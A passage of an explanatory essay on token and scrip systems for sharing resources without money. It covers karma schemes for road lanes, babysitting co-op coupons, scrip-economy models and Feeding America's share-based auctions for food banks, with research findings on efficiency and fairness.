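Nineteen of the 20 groups gained, and the gains are statistically significant. But people captured only about 15% to 21% of the possible gain, while the calculated equilibrium captures almost all of it. Whether people had two possible bids or could bid freely made no significant difference. Groups did somewhat better with high stakes than with low stakes, though the evidence for this is weak.

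The researchers also report that 90% of participants did better than under random allocation. They ranked participants by how much they gained and compared each tenth of the ranking with the same tenth under simulated coin tosses, and nine of the ten did better. This doesn't mean that 90% of people scored above the average for a coin toss. The better half gained between 24% and 32%, so with overall gains this small, the other half must have fallen short of that average. An unlucky half would also have fallen short under random allocation.

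Most of the bottom tenth had stopped playing. The software bid zero for these 23 dropouts, so they rarely won anything. When they are excluded, all 20 groups gained, and the average gains rise to between 9.7% and 15.5%. These higher figures overstate the mechanism's benefit, because active players beat a dropout whenever they bid at all. The researchers had planned to measure fairness by the spread of scores, but after the experiment they switched to comparing tenths, because the original measure would have rated an allocation as fair even if everyone did equally badly.

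The most common mistake was bidding too much when urgency was low. The top tenth of participants bid much as patient agents would in equilibrium, while the bottom tenth bid about the same whether they were urgent or not. Participants whose bids were, on average, within one token of the equilibrium bid gained almost as much as the theory predicts. Those who were two tokens off gained about half as much, and those three tokens off still gained in most treatments. Balances settled within about five rounds and then changed from round to round about as little as they would in equilibrium.

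Elokda and colleagues interpret the gains as a lower bound because the participants had no training. An extra test supports this: 28 graduate students from a game theory course had a median gain of 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants who played the same version. Most road users are probably more like the online participants, at least at first.

A quota might also be easier for people to use. In a 2012 experiment by Engelmann and Grimm, participants came close to the best possible result with a quota of 20 claims for 40 rounds, which matched how often their needs were urgent. When Elokda and colleagues simulated quotas that were half or twice the right size, honest players still captured about half of the possible gain, more than real people did with karma. But the simulated players made no mistakes, and a quota needs a fixed number of rounds.

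### Taking turns at fixed prices

Bidding every day is tiring, and commuters who bid don't know until the last moment which lane they will get. Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues (2026) raise both objections in *Token Economy for Fair and Efficient Dynamic Resource Allocation in Congestion Games* and propose fixed token tolls instead. The tolls can be negative, so people pay tokens for popular routes and earn them on unpopular ones.

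In the two-road example from the discussion of money tolls, one road always takes an hour, and the other takes half an hour if half the drivers use it. Suppose drivers pay one token to use the quicker road and receive one for using the slower road. Nobody can then use the quicker road more than half the time in the long run, so traffic splits evenly and everyone averages 45 minutes. The money toll produced the same split by sending the poorer half to the slow road every day. If drivers should instead spend a third of their days on the quicker road, they could pay two tokens for it and still receive one for using the slower road.

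Earlier designs of this kind covered two roads, or several roads of which each driver takes one. Pedroso and colleagues derive whole-number tolls for networks in which a route combines several roads. In their model, drivers know only their own balance and occasionally revise their habits, yet traffic ends up close to the efficient and fair split whether or not it starts in equilibrium.

Fixed tolls conserve tokens only on average. If 60 of 100 drivers take the quicker road on one day, the system collects 60 tokens and pays out 40. Tokens above the maximum balance disappear too. The model leaves out urgency, since a driver's benefit depends only on how many others use the same roads. A driver with saved tokens could still take the quicker road on an urgent day, but the price wouldn't rise when many drivers have urgent trips at once.

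Simpler remedies exist within karma itself. The two-bid version in the experiment did as well as free bidding, and its token balances and bids were more predictable. Its designers expect it to lose efficiency when urgency has more than two levels. They also suggest that people could decide only whether to compete, while software sets the size of the bid.

### Sharing computing capacity

Karma began in file sharing, according to *Fair Money* (Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis, 2024), and people have since proposed it for sharing computing power, where participants often supply the resource as well as use it. A group can lend machines it doesn't need this week, but without a record of past lending it has no better claim next month than a group that only borrows. Tokens provide that record and give groups a reason to lend. *Karma* (Vuppalapati et al., 2023) applies the idea to users whose demand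 for resources changes over time.

The number of tokens matters more when members supply the resource. Riehl and colleagues identify this as a major difficulty in many karma designs. People hoard tokens for emergencies if there are too few, and if there are too many, each token is worth so little that nobody lends to earn one. If the supply of machines grows or shrinks, the operator may have to adjust the number of tokens. This is less of a problem for road space, because the road exists whether or not anyone earns tokens.

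### Mistakes and permanently different needs

Unlike a lab with a one-off budget, a driver who wastes all 9 tokens on a trivial trip can get them back. If the daily refund is 1.5 tokens, this takes six days of giving way. The mistake still hurts the driver if one of those days turns out to be urgent. Careful bidding is only part of the answer, since many participants who lost out in the experiment had bid too little when their need was urgent.

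Permanent differences in need are harder to handle. Elokda and colleagues (2022) simulate a population in which ordinary agents are urgent 10% of the time and others are urgent more often. The table shows how often the agents with frequent needs get the resource when they compete for it.

| Agents with frequent needs | How often they are urgent | Success rate under karma | Success rate if the allocator knew everyone's urgency |
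|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the population | 20% of the time | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| 10% of the population | 50% of the time | 43.6% | 68.0% |
| 50% of the population | 20% of the time | 47.4% | 52.5% |
| 50% of the population | 50% of the time | 46.2% | 60.0% |

Under karma, agents who often have urgent needs win less often than others. In the long run, agents can spend only the tokens they receive, and all of them receive the same refund. Agents who often have urgent needs spend their tokens on high bids, while agents who rarely do can win many rounds with low bids on the same income.

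Elokda and colleagues regard this as a strength, because urgency is private and an agent uses it to compare its own days, not to compare its needs with other people's. Karma gives no advantage to someone who falsely claims to be urgent all the time, but it also can't help someone who really is, such as a driver who takes a relative to hospital every other day. The designers propose unequal refunds, like the one that gives food banks with more clients a larger share. A road authority could give carers or patients a larger refund, but it would have to check who qualifies, and karma otherwise works without that kind of information.

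## How agents become rich or poor in tokens

Conserving tokens keeps the average balance constant, but individual balances can still change. In the karma example, driver E lost an urgent trip because they had only two tokens. Agents can end up in E's position even if they all start with the same number of tokens, have the same needs and make no mistakes.

### Luck

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing but incompatible donor, and hospitals can arrange swaps between such pairs. But hospitals often match their easy-to-match pairs internally and send only the hard-to-match ones to a shared platform. The National Kidney Registry in the United States therefore credits hospitals for what they contribute.

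Ashlagi, Kerimov and colleagues study a simplified version of such a scheme in *The Power of Two in Token Systems*. In each round, one random agent asks for a service and gives one token to the agent that provides it. Everyone starts with zero tokens, and balances may go negative, so agents can always ask for service.

If only one random agent is available to help each time, every balance follows a random walk. In a group of ten, balances are typically about 13 tokens from zero after 1,000 rounds and about 130 after 100,000. They keep spreading forever, even though the agents are identical. Having more agents available makes no difference if the system picks among them at random. But if two random agents are available and the one with fewer tokens helps, balances stay close together. In a large group, the chance that an agent is more than five tokens from zero is then about 3% at most. In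 simulations with data from the Registry, hospitals' balances also stayed near their starting point, even though the hospitals differed greatly in size.

### The babysitting co-op

Most token systems don't allow negative balances, so agents who run out have to go without. *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977) describes the best-known case. Parents working on Capitol Hill in Washington looked after one another's children and paid in coupons, each worth half an hour of babysitting.

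At one point, many couples wanted to save coupons for a future evening out, so they stayed at home and looked for babysitting jobs. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out. As fewer couples went out, coupons became harder to earn, which made everyone more reluctant to spend them. The group couldn't increase its total savings this way. If twenty couples hold 200 coupons, they average ten each no matter how often they go out.

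The co-op tried setting how often couples had to go out, which failed. It then issued more coupons, which worked very well. Couples with a comfortable reserve went out more, which gave babysitting work to those running low. But the number of coupons kept growing until most couples felt rich and saw no reason to spend an evening babysitting, so those who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

Both crises depended on a fixed price. If couples could have bid for sitters, a shortage of coupons would have lowered the price of an evening and a glut would have raised it. Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) quotes a passage according to which the co-op's constitution set the price, so the extra coupons caused shortages of sitters instead of inflation. It also attributes the original lack of coupons to "contractionary fiscal policy",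 meaning that the co-op itself took in more coupons than it paid out.

One co-op is weak evidence for a general theory, but *The Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op* (2007) reports a laboratory experiment that strongly supported a model of the co-op with rational members.

### Why agents stop working

Researchers call the tokens in such systems "scrip". *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) models a large group in which one random agent at a time wants a service. An agent needs a token to ask. The others who are able to help decide whether to volunteer, and the system picks one volunteer at random. The requester's token then passes to that volunteer, so the total supply stays constant.

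In one example from Kash and colleagues, a service is worth 1 to the requester and costs the volunteer 0.08. An agent with plenty of tokens gains nothing from one more until the day it would otherwise run out. If agents make one request a day on average and a benefit loses about 3% of its value for each day's delay, a token is worth earning only if the agent expects to need it within roughly 84 days. So each agent volunteers only while its balance is below some threshold. Kash and colleagues prove that these threshold strategies form an approximate equilibrium when there are enough agents and they are sufficiently patient.

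Token balances become unequal whatever the initial distribution. If every agent stops providing services once it has nine tokens, and there are 4.5 tokens per agent, every balance from zero to nine eventually becomes equally common. A tenth of the agents then can't pay for a service, and another tenth won't provide one.

With identical agents, though, nobody stays poor forever. In this example, an agent that starts with no tokens misses on average 4.5 more requests over the whole future than one that starts with nine. The first token prevents 0.9 missed requests on average, and the ninth only 0.1. Spending too much early therefore does limited damage, and most of that damage comes from spending the last few tokens.

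Welfare depends on how many agents have a token when they need one, so a larger supply helps up to a point. Raising the average from 4.5 to 6 tokens per agent would cut the share of agents with none from 10% to under 4% if thresholds stayed at nine. But agents with more tokens take longer to run out, so they lower their thresholds. If the supply is large enough, there are more tokens than agents are willing to hold, and nobody volunteers. In the example with a cost of 0.08, volunteering stops somewhere between 10.25 and 10.5 tokens per agent.

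The collapse is sudden because when some agents lower their thresholds, others do the same. When some agents stop volunteering, the remaining volunteers get more work. They can then rebuild their balances quickly, so they need smaller reserves and lower their own thresholds. The best token supply is just below the level that causes a collapse, and adding more tokens after a collapse doesn't help.

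Doubling the price of a service has the same effect as halving everyone's tokens, so a designer can correct for too many or too few tokens by changing the price. Kash and colleagues regard a collapse as a sign that the price needs adjusting, and suggest adjusting it slowly enough that agents don't plan around the changes. They expect that letting prices move freely would prevent collapses, but it could lead to speculation and would add the work of negotiating. Their model treats all of an agent's requests as equally valuable, so it measures how many requests the system meets but not whether those are the urgent ones.

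### Greater need and fewer chances to earn

Some agents stay poor because they ask for more services than they get the chance to provide. Kash and colleagues derive the share of its requests such an agent can pay for. Let R be the agent's chance of earning a token in a round when it is willing to work, divided by its chance of needing one. With a threshold of k, the share is

(R − Rᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − Rᵏ⁺¹)

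or k/(k + 1) when R is exactly 1. For a threshold of nine, this gives the following results.

| Chances to earn for each request (R) | Share of requests the agent can pay for |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 78% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 1.25 | 97% |
| 2 | 99.9% |

If an agent's needs double while its chances to earn stay the same, it moves from the third row to the first. It then gets half of the services it needs, which is only 11% more services than it got before. As in karma, agents with frequent needs are limited by what they can earn.

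Chances to earn may also depend on who can serve whom. *When do token systems stabilize?* (Sentenac, Yang and Yu, 2026) extends the kidney exchange model to agents that can serve only certain others. If a group's members ask for service more often than there is a member available to provide it, the group drifts into debt whichever available agent the system picks.

They give an example with five agents, which could be one central hospital and four outlying ones that cooperate only with the centre. All five ask equally often. For each request, the system draws two candidates at random from the hospital that asked and its partners. A hospital may serve itself, in which case no token moves. The four outlying hospitals make 80% of the requests, but at least one of them is a candidate for only 79.2% of requests. Even if they got every job they could do, they would together lose 8 tokens to the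 centre every 1,000 rounds. With three outlying hospitals instead of four, the balances are stable.

Sentenac and colleagues also prove that giving the job to the candidate with the fewest tokens stabilises every system that any such rule can stabilise. If the outlying hospitals still fall into debt under that rule, only more partnerships or a different price can fix this.

### Hoarders, altruists and false identities

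Hoarders collect tokens for their own sake and always volunteer to work for them. Kash and colleagues mention the computing project SETI@home, where some contributors returned fake results to climb the rankings. In a scrip system, tokens that hoarders keep stop circulating, so other agents run out more often. The designer can offset this by issuing more tokens. Hoarders also prevent the system from collapsing, because somebody is always willing to work for another token.

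Altruists volunteer even when the requester can't pay. A few of them make ordinary agents better off, but they also weaken the reason to earn tokens. In one calculation, each agent can meet 1% of requests, makes one request a day, gains 1 from a service and loses 0.1 by providing one. With 1,145 altruists, the chance that none of them can help is about one in 100,000. An agent then loses so little by never working, even counting the distant future, that doing even one job isn't worthwhile. Fewer altruists can also make the token system collapse. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007) point out that ordinary agents may then be worse off than with no altruists. The designer can avoid this by reducing the supply of tokens as altruists join.

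False identities help an agent earn, because the system is more likely to pick a volunteer with several accounts. If each account is equally likely to get the job, a second account doubles R. In the table above, an agent in the first row could then pay for 90% of its requests instead of 50%, while one in the third row would gain only about 10 percentage points. A modest cost for each account may therefore deter most people.

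However, every false account takes work from honest agents, which gives them more reason to open false accounts too. False accounts also make a collapse more likely. If a fifth of agents each open one extra account, the system in the earlier example collapses at 9.5 tokens per agent, where it would otherwise work almost perfectly.

Collusion is mostly harmless here, although it counted as an attack in the robust guarantees. Agents who share their tokens can all make requests as long as anyone in the group has a token. They also need to work less often, which leaves more jobs for others. The main danger is again that easier earning brings the system closer to collapse. Kash and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from letting agents borrow from one another, so an official loan scheme could provide it to everyone.

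### When permanent exclusion is optimal

In the scrip model, identical agents move in and out of poverty. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) shows that a planner's best rule can instead exclude an agent forever. In its model, a planner decides in each round whether to supply a good to a single agent. In one example, the good costs 0.5 to supply and is worth 0.6 to the agent in 60% of rounds and 0.4 in the others. The planner wants to supply it only when it is worth 0.6, but the agent always wants it.

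Since the planner can't charge money, it must reward the agent for passing up the good when the value is low. Under the best rule, the planner tracks how much future benefit it has promised the agent, as a percentage of what the agent would get if served in every round. Suppose the promise is 58% and each round counts 5% less than the one before. If the agent takes the good, the promise falls to about 56%. If the agent passes, the promise rises to about 60%, which is just enough to make passing worthwhile when the value is low.

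A long run of high values therefore uses up the promise. Once it is below 23%, it falls whatever the agent does, and at zero the agent never gets the good again. A long run of low values raises the promise, and at 100% the agent gets the good in every round, even when it is worth less than it costs. Guo and Hörner call the first kind of agent "terminated" and the second "tenured". If the planner starts with the best promise, the odds of termination against tenure are (0.5 − 0.4)/0.4 to (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6, or 3 to 2. So 60% of agents end up permanently excluded and 40% permanently favoured, although all started with the same promise and the same pattern of needs. More patience doesn't change these odds.

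Both outcomes are wasteful, but the rule is still the best available because it delays the waste as long as possible. When values persist from one round to the next, an agent that passes today expects to gain less in the near future, so the planner has to promise it more, and the promise reaches one of the extremes sooner.

This result concerns one agent and a planner with a cost of supply, so it doesn't show that tokens circulating within a group will concentrate in the same way. It also depends on the planner keeping its promise, even though both the planner and the agent would gain by starting again with a new one after a termination. An agent who expects a fresh start has less to lose by claiming the good when it doesn't need it.

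### Charging poor buyers less

*Memory-Based Mechanisms for Economic Agents* (Dollberg and Zohar, 2017) studies prices that depend on the buyer's token balance. In each round, agents meet in random pairs, one as buyer and one as seller. The buyer gains 5 from the service, the seller loses 3 by providing it, and the discount factor is 0.99. Agents can hold zero, one or two tokens, so a buyer with none can't buy and a seller holding two tokens has nothing to gain by selling.

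If every service costs one token, the best token supply leaves a third of the agents with no tokens, a third with one and a third with two. A trade then happens in four out of nine meetings. Dollberg and Zohar change only the price for buyers with one token, who sometimes keep it after the purchase. Buyers with two tokens always pay. The total number of tokens stays the same, because the seller receives one only when the buyer gives one up.

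| Chance that a poor buyer keeps the token | Agents with 0, 1 and 2 tokens | Meetings that lead to a trade | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 44.4% | 44.4 |
| 15% | 32.4%, 35.2%, 32.4% | 45.7% | 45.7 |

The discount raises welfare by about 3% because more agents stay in the middle, where they can both buy and sell. The chance that a poor buyer pays nothing can be at most about 0.1507. A seller who already has one token values a second at about 3.53. At that limit, the seller has an 85% chance of receiving a token from a poor buyer, so the expected reward is 3.00, which equals the cost of providing the service. With a larger discount, these sellers would turn poor buyers away.

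The discount also rewards agents for looking poor. An agent with two tokens could put one in each of two accounts and always qualify. Sellers and the system also need to know buyers' balances, which reveals who is desperate. These problems may outweigh a gain of 3%, though the gain could be larger in systems where more agents run out of tokens.

### Other remedies and their costs

Equal refunds, as in karma, are the most dependable remedy because agents receive them whatever mistakes they have made. They suit road space, which drivers don't have to supply. In a babysitting co-op, the refunds would have to come out of the sitters' pay. Suppose an evening costs 6 coupons and all 20 couples share the payment equally. The sitter would get 0.3 coupons for three hours' work, and so would every couple that stayed at home. A small levy would do less harm, but it may have to be very small, since losing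 15% of the expected payment was enough to make some of Dollberg and Zohar's sellers refuse.

Balance caps keep tokens in circulation, but an agent at the cap has no reason to yield or to work. A low cap also limits how much agents can save against bad luck. If agents have as many chances to earn as to spend, and the average balance is half the cap, a cap of 4 leaves 20% of agents with no tokens, a cap of 9 leaves 10%, and a cap of 19 leaves 5%. The karma experiment also set its cap at twice the average balance. People with rare but very urgent needs lose the most from a low cap, since they rely on saving.

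Loans help agents who are only temporarily short of tokens, but borrowers may abandon their accounts and return under new names. Loans therefore work best where identities are hard to change, as with hospitals. In a version of Guo and Hörner's model where the borrower can default, the lender stops lending when the borrower's entitlement to future loans becomes very small, lets it build up again, and resumes once the borrower has enough to lose. Kash and colleagues would remove the reason to leave and rejoin by starting newcomers with no tokens and lowering the price as the group grows, but this makes every honest newcomer token-poor.

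The system can also give poorer agents the first chance to earn, as in the kidney model. This takes no tokens from anyone, but it makes earning easier for agents who run out, so they have less reason to save and the system may collapse sooner. In *Blind Dynamic Resource Allocation in Closed Networks via Mirror Backpressure* (2019), by Yash Kanoria and Pengyu Qian, a central planner goes further, picking the compatible provider with the lowest balance and sometimes refusing requests to keep tokens circulating. Total welfare approaches the best possible level, and the planner doesn't need to know how often each agent will ask. But the planner decides who serves and who waits, so this approach is better suited to organisations that can assign work than to groups of volunteers.

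### How real wealth can return

All these remedies for token poverty assume that money can't buy tokens. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012), the companion to their main paper, Kash and colleagues call this assumption crucial to their model but don't test it. The argument that follows is therefore about incentives, not observed behavior.

If members of the babysitting co-op could sell coupons for cash, poorer couples would have a reason to keep babysitting after they had enough coupons for themselves. This would make a collapse less likely, because somebody would always want another coupon. But the co-op would become an ordinary market for babysitters, in which richer couples bought coupons and went out while poorer ones babysat for them.

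A ban on selling tokens doesn't stop people from paying each other directly. In the earlier example of the 100-euro sale, the rich agent could pay the poor one to bid zero. Both would gain, and the token accounts would show nothing unusual, but wealth would again decide who gets the good. Such deals are difficult between drivers who meet at random and bid in secret, but much easier between three laboratories that share an instrument every week.

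Agents can also get more tokens by opening extra accounts. In a karma scheme with equal refunds, a second account brings a second refund every day, whether or not its owner ever gives way. Charging for accounts discourages poor agents more than rich ones, since a fee of 50 euros would be worth 5 units of benefit to the poor agent and only 0.5 to the rich agent. Linking each account to a verified person prevents people from opening extra accounts, although a rich person could still pay other people for theirs.

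Some token systems deliberately include payments in money. Sentenac and colleagues cite a design by Xing Hu, Zhixi Wan and Qichuan Yin for groups whose members come and go. The design limits how many tokens a member can hold and uses payments in money when a member reaches a limit or leaves. These payments keep trade going when a pure token system would stop, but a member who runs out of tokens may also have too little money to pay.

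Even if nobody breaks the rules, running out of tokens is less of a problem for the rich. A rich couple with no coupons can hire a babysitter, and a rich laboratory can rent an instrument elsewhere, while poorer members have to wait. The rich can therefore keep fewer tokens in reserve, and they have less reason to earn them by serving others. An affordable outside supplier affects the rest of the group much as the altruists in Kash and colleagues' model do, by meeting some requests without a token and leaving fewer members willing to work for one.

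## Food banks: a token market among large and small members

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Since July 2005 the food banks have bid for part of this food using tokens called "shares". The food banks range from charities with a couple of employees to city operations with dozens, so the system is a long-running test of whether tokens protect small participants. Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the system and has written most of the studies of it.

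### The queue before 2005

Manufacturers and distributors donate food they can't sell, usually by the truckload. Before 2005, Feeding America offered each load to one food bank at a time. It ranked food banks by how much it had already offered them compared with their need, which depended mainly on the number of poor people in their area. The top-ranked food bank had four to six hours to accept the load, which it then had to collect at its own expense. A refused load counted towards a food bank's total as much as an accepted one, because donors stop calling when nobody takes their food.

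The queue did divide food by weight roughly in proportion to need. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, finds that a food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more pounds. But Feeding America treated every pound alike, and it knew little about the food that food banks got elsewhere, which made up three-quarters of their supply. It offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Milk or eggs could go to a food bank with full refrigerators and spoil there. According to Slow Boring, one director had to send a truck across the continent or lose her place in line.

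### How shares work

Selling the food would have shown which food banks wanted it most, but Feeding America feared that their budgets would depend on fund-raising, which may be hardest in the poorest areas. A committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and Chicago professors spent more than a year designing an alternative, the Choice System.

Feeding America gives out shares in proportion to need. Under the formula in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2015), a person below the poverty line counts as 0.73, a person between that line and 185% of it as 0.22, and everyone else as 0.05. A food bank's need is its weighted total divided by the national total. Food banks can't sell shares for money.

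Bidding closes at noon and 4 pm on weekdays, and loads appear on a website at least two hours beforehand. Food banks submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays its own bid. Prendergast had argued for a second-price auction, but the rest of the committee preferred this rule because it was clearer. It also keeps losing bidders from pushing up the refund.

At midnight, Feeding America returns the day's spent shares to all food banks in proportion to need. If they spend 200,000 shares in a day, roughly the average for 2012, a food bank with 0.3% of national need gets back 600. This rule reassured directors who expected the big food banks to take all the best loads. Prendergast remembers that one of them was pleased to realise that if Los Angeles spent a lot of shares on frozen chicken, the other food banks would get those shares that night.

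The refund keeps the number of shares constant from day to day. Over longer periods, Feeding America adjusts the number in proportion to the weight of food in the system, so that past prices remain a good guide to what to bid. This matters most to small food banks, which bid less often and so know less about prices. A food bank that has saved 200,000 shares receives no more until it spends some.

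Food banks can bid as low as −2,000 shares, earning shares for taking a load that nobody wants. They can also auction their own surplus and receive the buyer's shares, minus a 10% tax. The committee wanted to account for some food banks having generous local donors, but it found exceptions to every statistic that might have measured this. It taxed sellers instead, reasoning that a food bank with food to sell probably has enough.

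### Protecting the small food banks

John Arnold, who ran a food bank in western Michigan and sat on the committee, told Prendergast early on, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He said he didn't believe in markets but was willing to listen. Over time, Prendergast found that many of the directors' objections were more about details that might favour stronger food banks than about markets in principle. The committee dealt with these one at a time.

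| Worry | Rule | How much food banks used it |
|---|---|---|
| Large food banks can pay someone to watch an auction and bid last | Sealed bids with two fixed deadlines a day | Applies to every auction |
| A small food bank can't use a whole truckload | Several food banks can bid jointly and split the load | 1.2% to 2% of winning bids, 2005–2011 |
| The best loads cost more than a small food bank has | Interest-free credit for food banks with below-median need | 4% of winning bids in the first 18 months, about 11% in 2008–2011 |
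| A small food bank has no staff to do the bidding | Feeding America can bid on its behalf | Only to cover short absences |
| The formula misses a need, for example after a factory closes | A committee of directors can raise a food bank's measured need by up to 50% for up to three years | The committee never met |

Credit matters because truckloads are about the same size whoever buys them, so a small food bank with as many shares per client as a large one may still have too few shares for a single load of cereal. Suppose the food bank that gets 600 shares a night has saved 5,000 and wants a load that costs 9,000. It can borrow 4,000 and repay the debt with half of its nightly refund, which takes 14 trading days. It can't borrow again until it has repaid the debt. There is little risk of default because Feeding America collects the repayments itself.

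The borrowers used credit as the committee intended. Prendergast (2016), in a later draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, finds that food bought on credit cost 4.7 times as much per pound as other food. Joint bidding was rarer than borrowing, but the five food banks that relied on it most won half their loads that way.

### What the food banks bought

Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Many food banks already get plenty of produce from local donors, and it spoils quickly, so its low price doesn't necessarily mean they dislike it.

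Prendergast splits the food into cheaper and more expensive types, and the food banks by whether they bought more or less of the expensive types than average. Those that bought more probably have better local donors and so already have the staples. The table shows what a food bank of average size in each group received per year, assuming for now that both groups spent all their shares.

| | Cheaper food (million pounds) | More expensive food (million pounds) |
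|---|---|---|
| The same food divided as the queue would have done | 1.91 | 0.57 |
| Food banks that favoured expensive food | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Food banks that favoured cheap food | 2.30 | 0.51 |

The first group left more of its shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. After adjusting for this, Prendergast finds that the second group got 66% more low-priced food and 10% more high-priced food than under the queue, while the first group got less of both.

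Large food banks tended to behave like the first group. Under the queue, a food bank with twice the need got twice the food. In the 2016 draft's figures for 2006 to 2011, it got only about 35% more, because larger food banks chose food that took more shares per pound and saved more of their shares. In the published version, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast reports that small food banks acquired 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Budgets per client were the same, so this gap comes from what food banks chose to buy. The gap somewhat overstates the small food banks' advantage, since many of their extra pounds were food that took fewer shares per pound.

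### What the change was worth

The published paper estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also collected food from closer by, which saved another $16 million a year, and donations rose by over 100 million pounds.

There is a simple reason to expect food banks to gain. The queue gave out food in proportion to need, and Feeding America gives out shares in the same proportion. At market prices, a food bank's shares should therefore be just enough to buy the mix that the queue would have given it. If it buys something else, it presumably likes that better. (This ignores bad luck in the auctions and the difficulty of buying in whole truckloads.)

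The size of the gain is harder to work out. Suppose a food bank with plenty of staples gives up 700 pounds of cheap food for 100 pounds of expensive food, at the market rate of 7 to 1. The first expensive pound is worth 11 cheap pounds to it, and the last is worth 7. If the value falls steadily, the average is 9, so the food bank gains the equivalent of 2 cheap pounds on each of the 100, or 200 in all. The auctions reveal the exchange rate and the quantity traded, but not the value of the first pound, which depends on what was already in the warehouse.

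Prendergast's 2016 draft fills this gap by assuming that value falls in a straight line, as in the example. It estimated a gain equivalent to 260 million pounds of food a year, or almost one extra pound for every pound that went through the system. The published estimate is far lower, at 21%, so the result depends heavily on the model.

*Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks*, a Chicago Booth essay by Prendergast, explains how shares are converted into dollars for an earlier estimate of $70 million a year. An extra mile by truck costs about 80 cents. If a food bank bids 160 fewer shares for a load that is 1,000 miles further away, those shares are worth $800 to it, or $5 each.

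The before-and-after comparison is weakest as evidence about donations. All the food banks switched on the same day, so no group kept the queue for comparison. In the first seven months, the system handled 192 million pounds of food, compared with about 140 million in a normal year. The increase coincided with the launch, but Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans two months later and may also have prompted donations. Over the next decade, the total food Feeding America handled grew from 2 billion to 4 billion pounds a year, partly through purchases, so much else was changing too. Some of the roughly 12 million pounds a year that food banks themselves put up for auction may not be new supply either, since they were already sharing 86 million pounds a year informally before the change.

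This problem affects the 21% figure less, because the figure compares two ways of dividing food rather than two periods of donations. But it measures what food banks wanted, and nobody has compared what their clients ate under the two methods.

### Altmann's comparison with other rules

A later study, Altmann's *Choice by Design*, estimates what each food bank needed at different times and simulates how it would have fared under other rules. The study uses 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017, including the losing bids. After a food bank wins a load of refrigerated food, for example, it is about a third less likely to bid on that type in the following days, and then its bidding gradually recovers. Altmann uses these drops in bidding to infer how full each warehouse is and how much arrives from local donors, neither of which Feeding America can see.

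In the simulations, food banks adjust their behaviour to each rule. The table gives each rule's benefit as the amount of food that would be equally useful under the Choice System, with more weight on food banks with greater need. The total supply is 320 tons a day.

| Rule | Benefit (tons a day) | Food that finds a taker (tons a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice System | 320 | 300 |
| Auctions held one load at a time | 270 | 295 |
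| Offers to every food bank in turn, nearest first | 240 | 307 |
| Offers to every food bank in turn, in queue order | 232 | 303 |
| The old queue, with ten offers per load | 215 | 227 |
| One offer, to the nearest food bank | 64 | 62 |

Replacing the queue helped food banks as much as an extra 105 tons of food a day would have, equal to 32.7% of the supply. Without the weights for need, the gain is 27%, which is closer to Prendergast's 21%. Under the queue, food banks were about three times as likely to accept any given load, because they didn't know when they would next be offered the food they wanted.

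Of the 105 tons, 17 come from offering each load to everyone, 38 from letting food banks bid and 50 from auctioning many loads at once, so that bidders can see the day's whole supply before choosing. The last two figures could each be off by about 30 tons in either direction. Altmann didn't simulate a batch system without bids, because it would be too hard to compute, so these figures don't establish that the batches matter more than the tokens.

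On average across the simulations, 87.9% of food banks do better under the Choice System, and none is worse off by a statistically significant amount. Food banks serving known food deserts all gain significantly. The likely losers tend to have below-average need, and they did well under the queue by accepting almost anything that others had turned down. Apart from them, a food bank's size is almost unrelated to how much it gained.

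Altmann holds donations fixed, so the totals leave out any increase in donations that the system caused. The totals also require a common scale across food banks, which tokens don't provide. Altmann gets one by assuming that the unexplained part of a food bank's preference for particular loads has the same variance at every food bank. This assumption can't be tested with the bids.

The study also casts doubt on the $115 million. Prendergast found that winning bids fall by about 0.16 shares per extra mile, the same rate as in the example above. Altmann gets nearly the same figure from winning bids, but an average of 39 shares per mile after accounting for losing bids and food banks that didn't bid. At 80 cents a mile, a share would then be worth about 2 cents instead of $5. The value of loads, measured in shares, also varies much more in Altmann's model, so the total gain isn't necessarily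 smaller, but a dollar figure based on winning bids alone is unreliable.

### The system since 2013

The average price had mostly stayed between 0.13 and 0.24 shares per pound, but it fell to 0.07 in 2013 and 0.06 in 2014. By 2014 a quarter of loads sold at negative prices, up from 5% in 2010 and 2011. Prendergast suspected that the mix of food had changed. The rule for issuing shares doesn't account for the mix because it is based only on pounds.

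Produce was a problem because an auction takes at least a day and produce spoils. Around 2015, Feeding America moved it to a faster platform that gives it to whichever food bank can collect it soonest. According to Prendergast's essay for Chicago Booth, discount stores now buy much of the surplus that manufacturers used to donate, so the quality of donations has fallen and some of the wealthier food banks have mostly stopped bidding.

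The auctions were still running twice a day in November 2025, when Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* followed a food bank in Columbia, Missouri. The food bank won a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares. It wanted baby formula too, which was scarce because of a government shutdown, but a food bank in New York bought the load for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account.

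*Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most* (Levitt, May 2026) reports that researchers redesigned a matching algorithm for Feeding America, which then sent more donations to smaller food banks and wasted less. The Choice System is an auction, so the algorithm probably handles food outside it.

### Did the market favour the strong?

Arnold changed his mind and became one of the system's keenest users, mostly buying large quantities of food that sold for few tokens. Most of the evidence supports his new view, since the small food banks got more food per client and nearly nine in ten food banks gained in Altmann's simulations.

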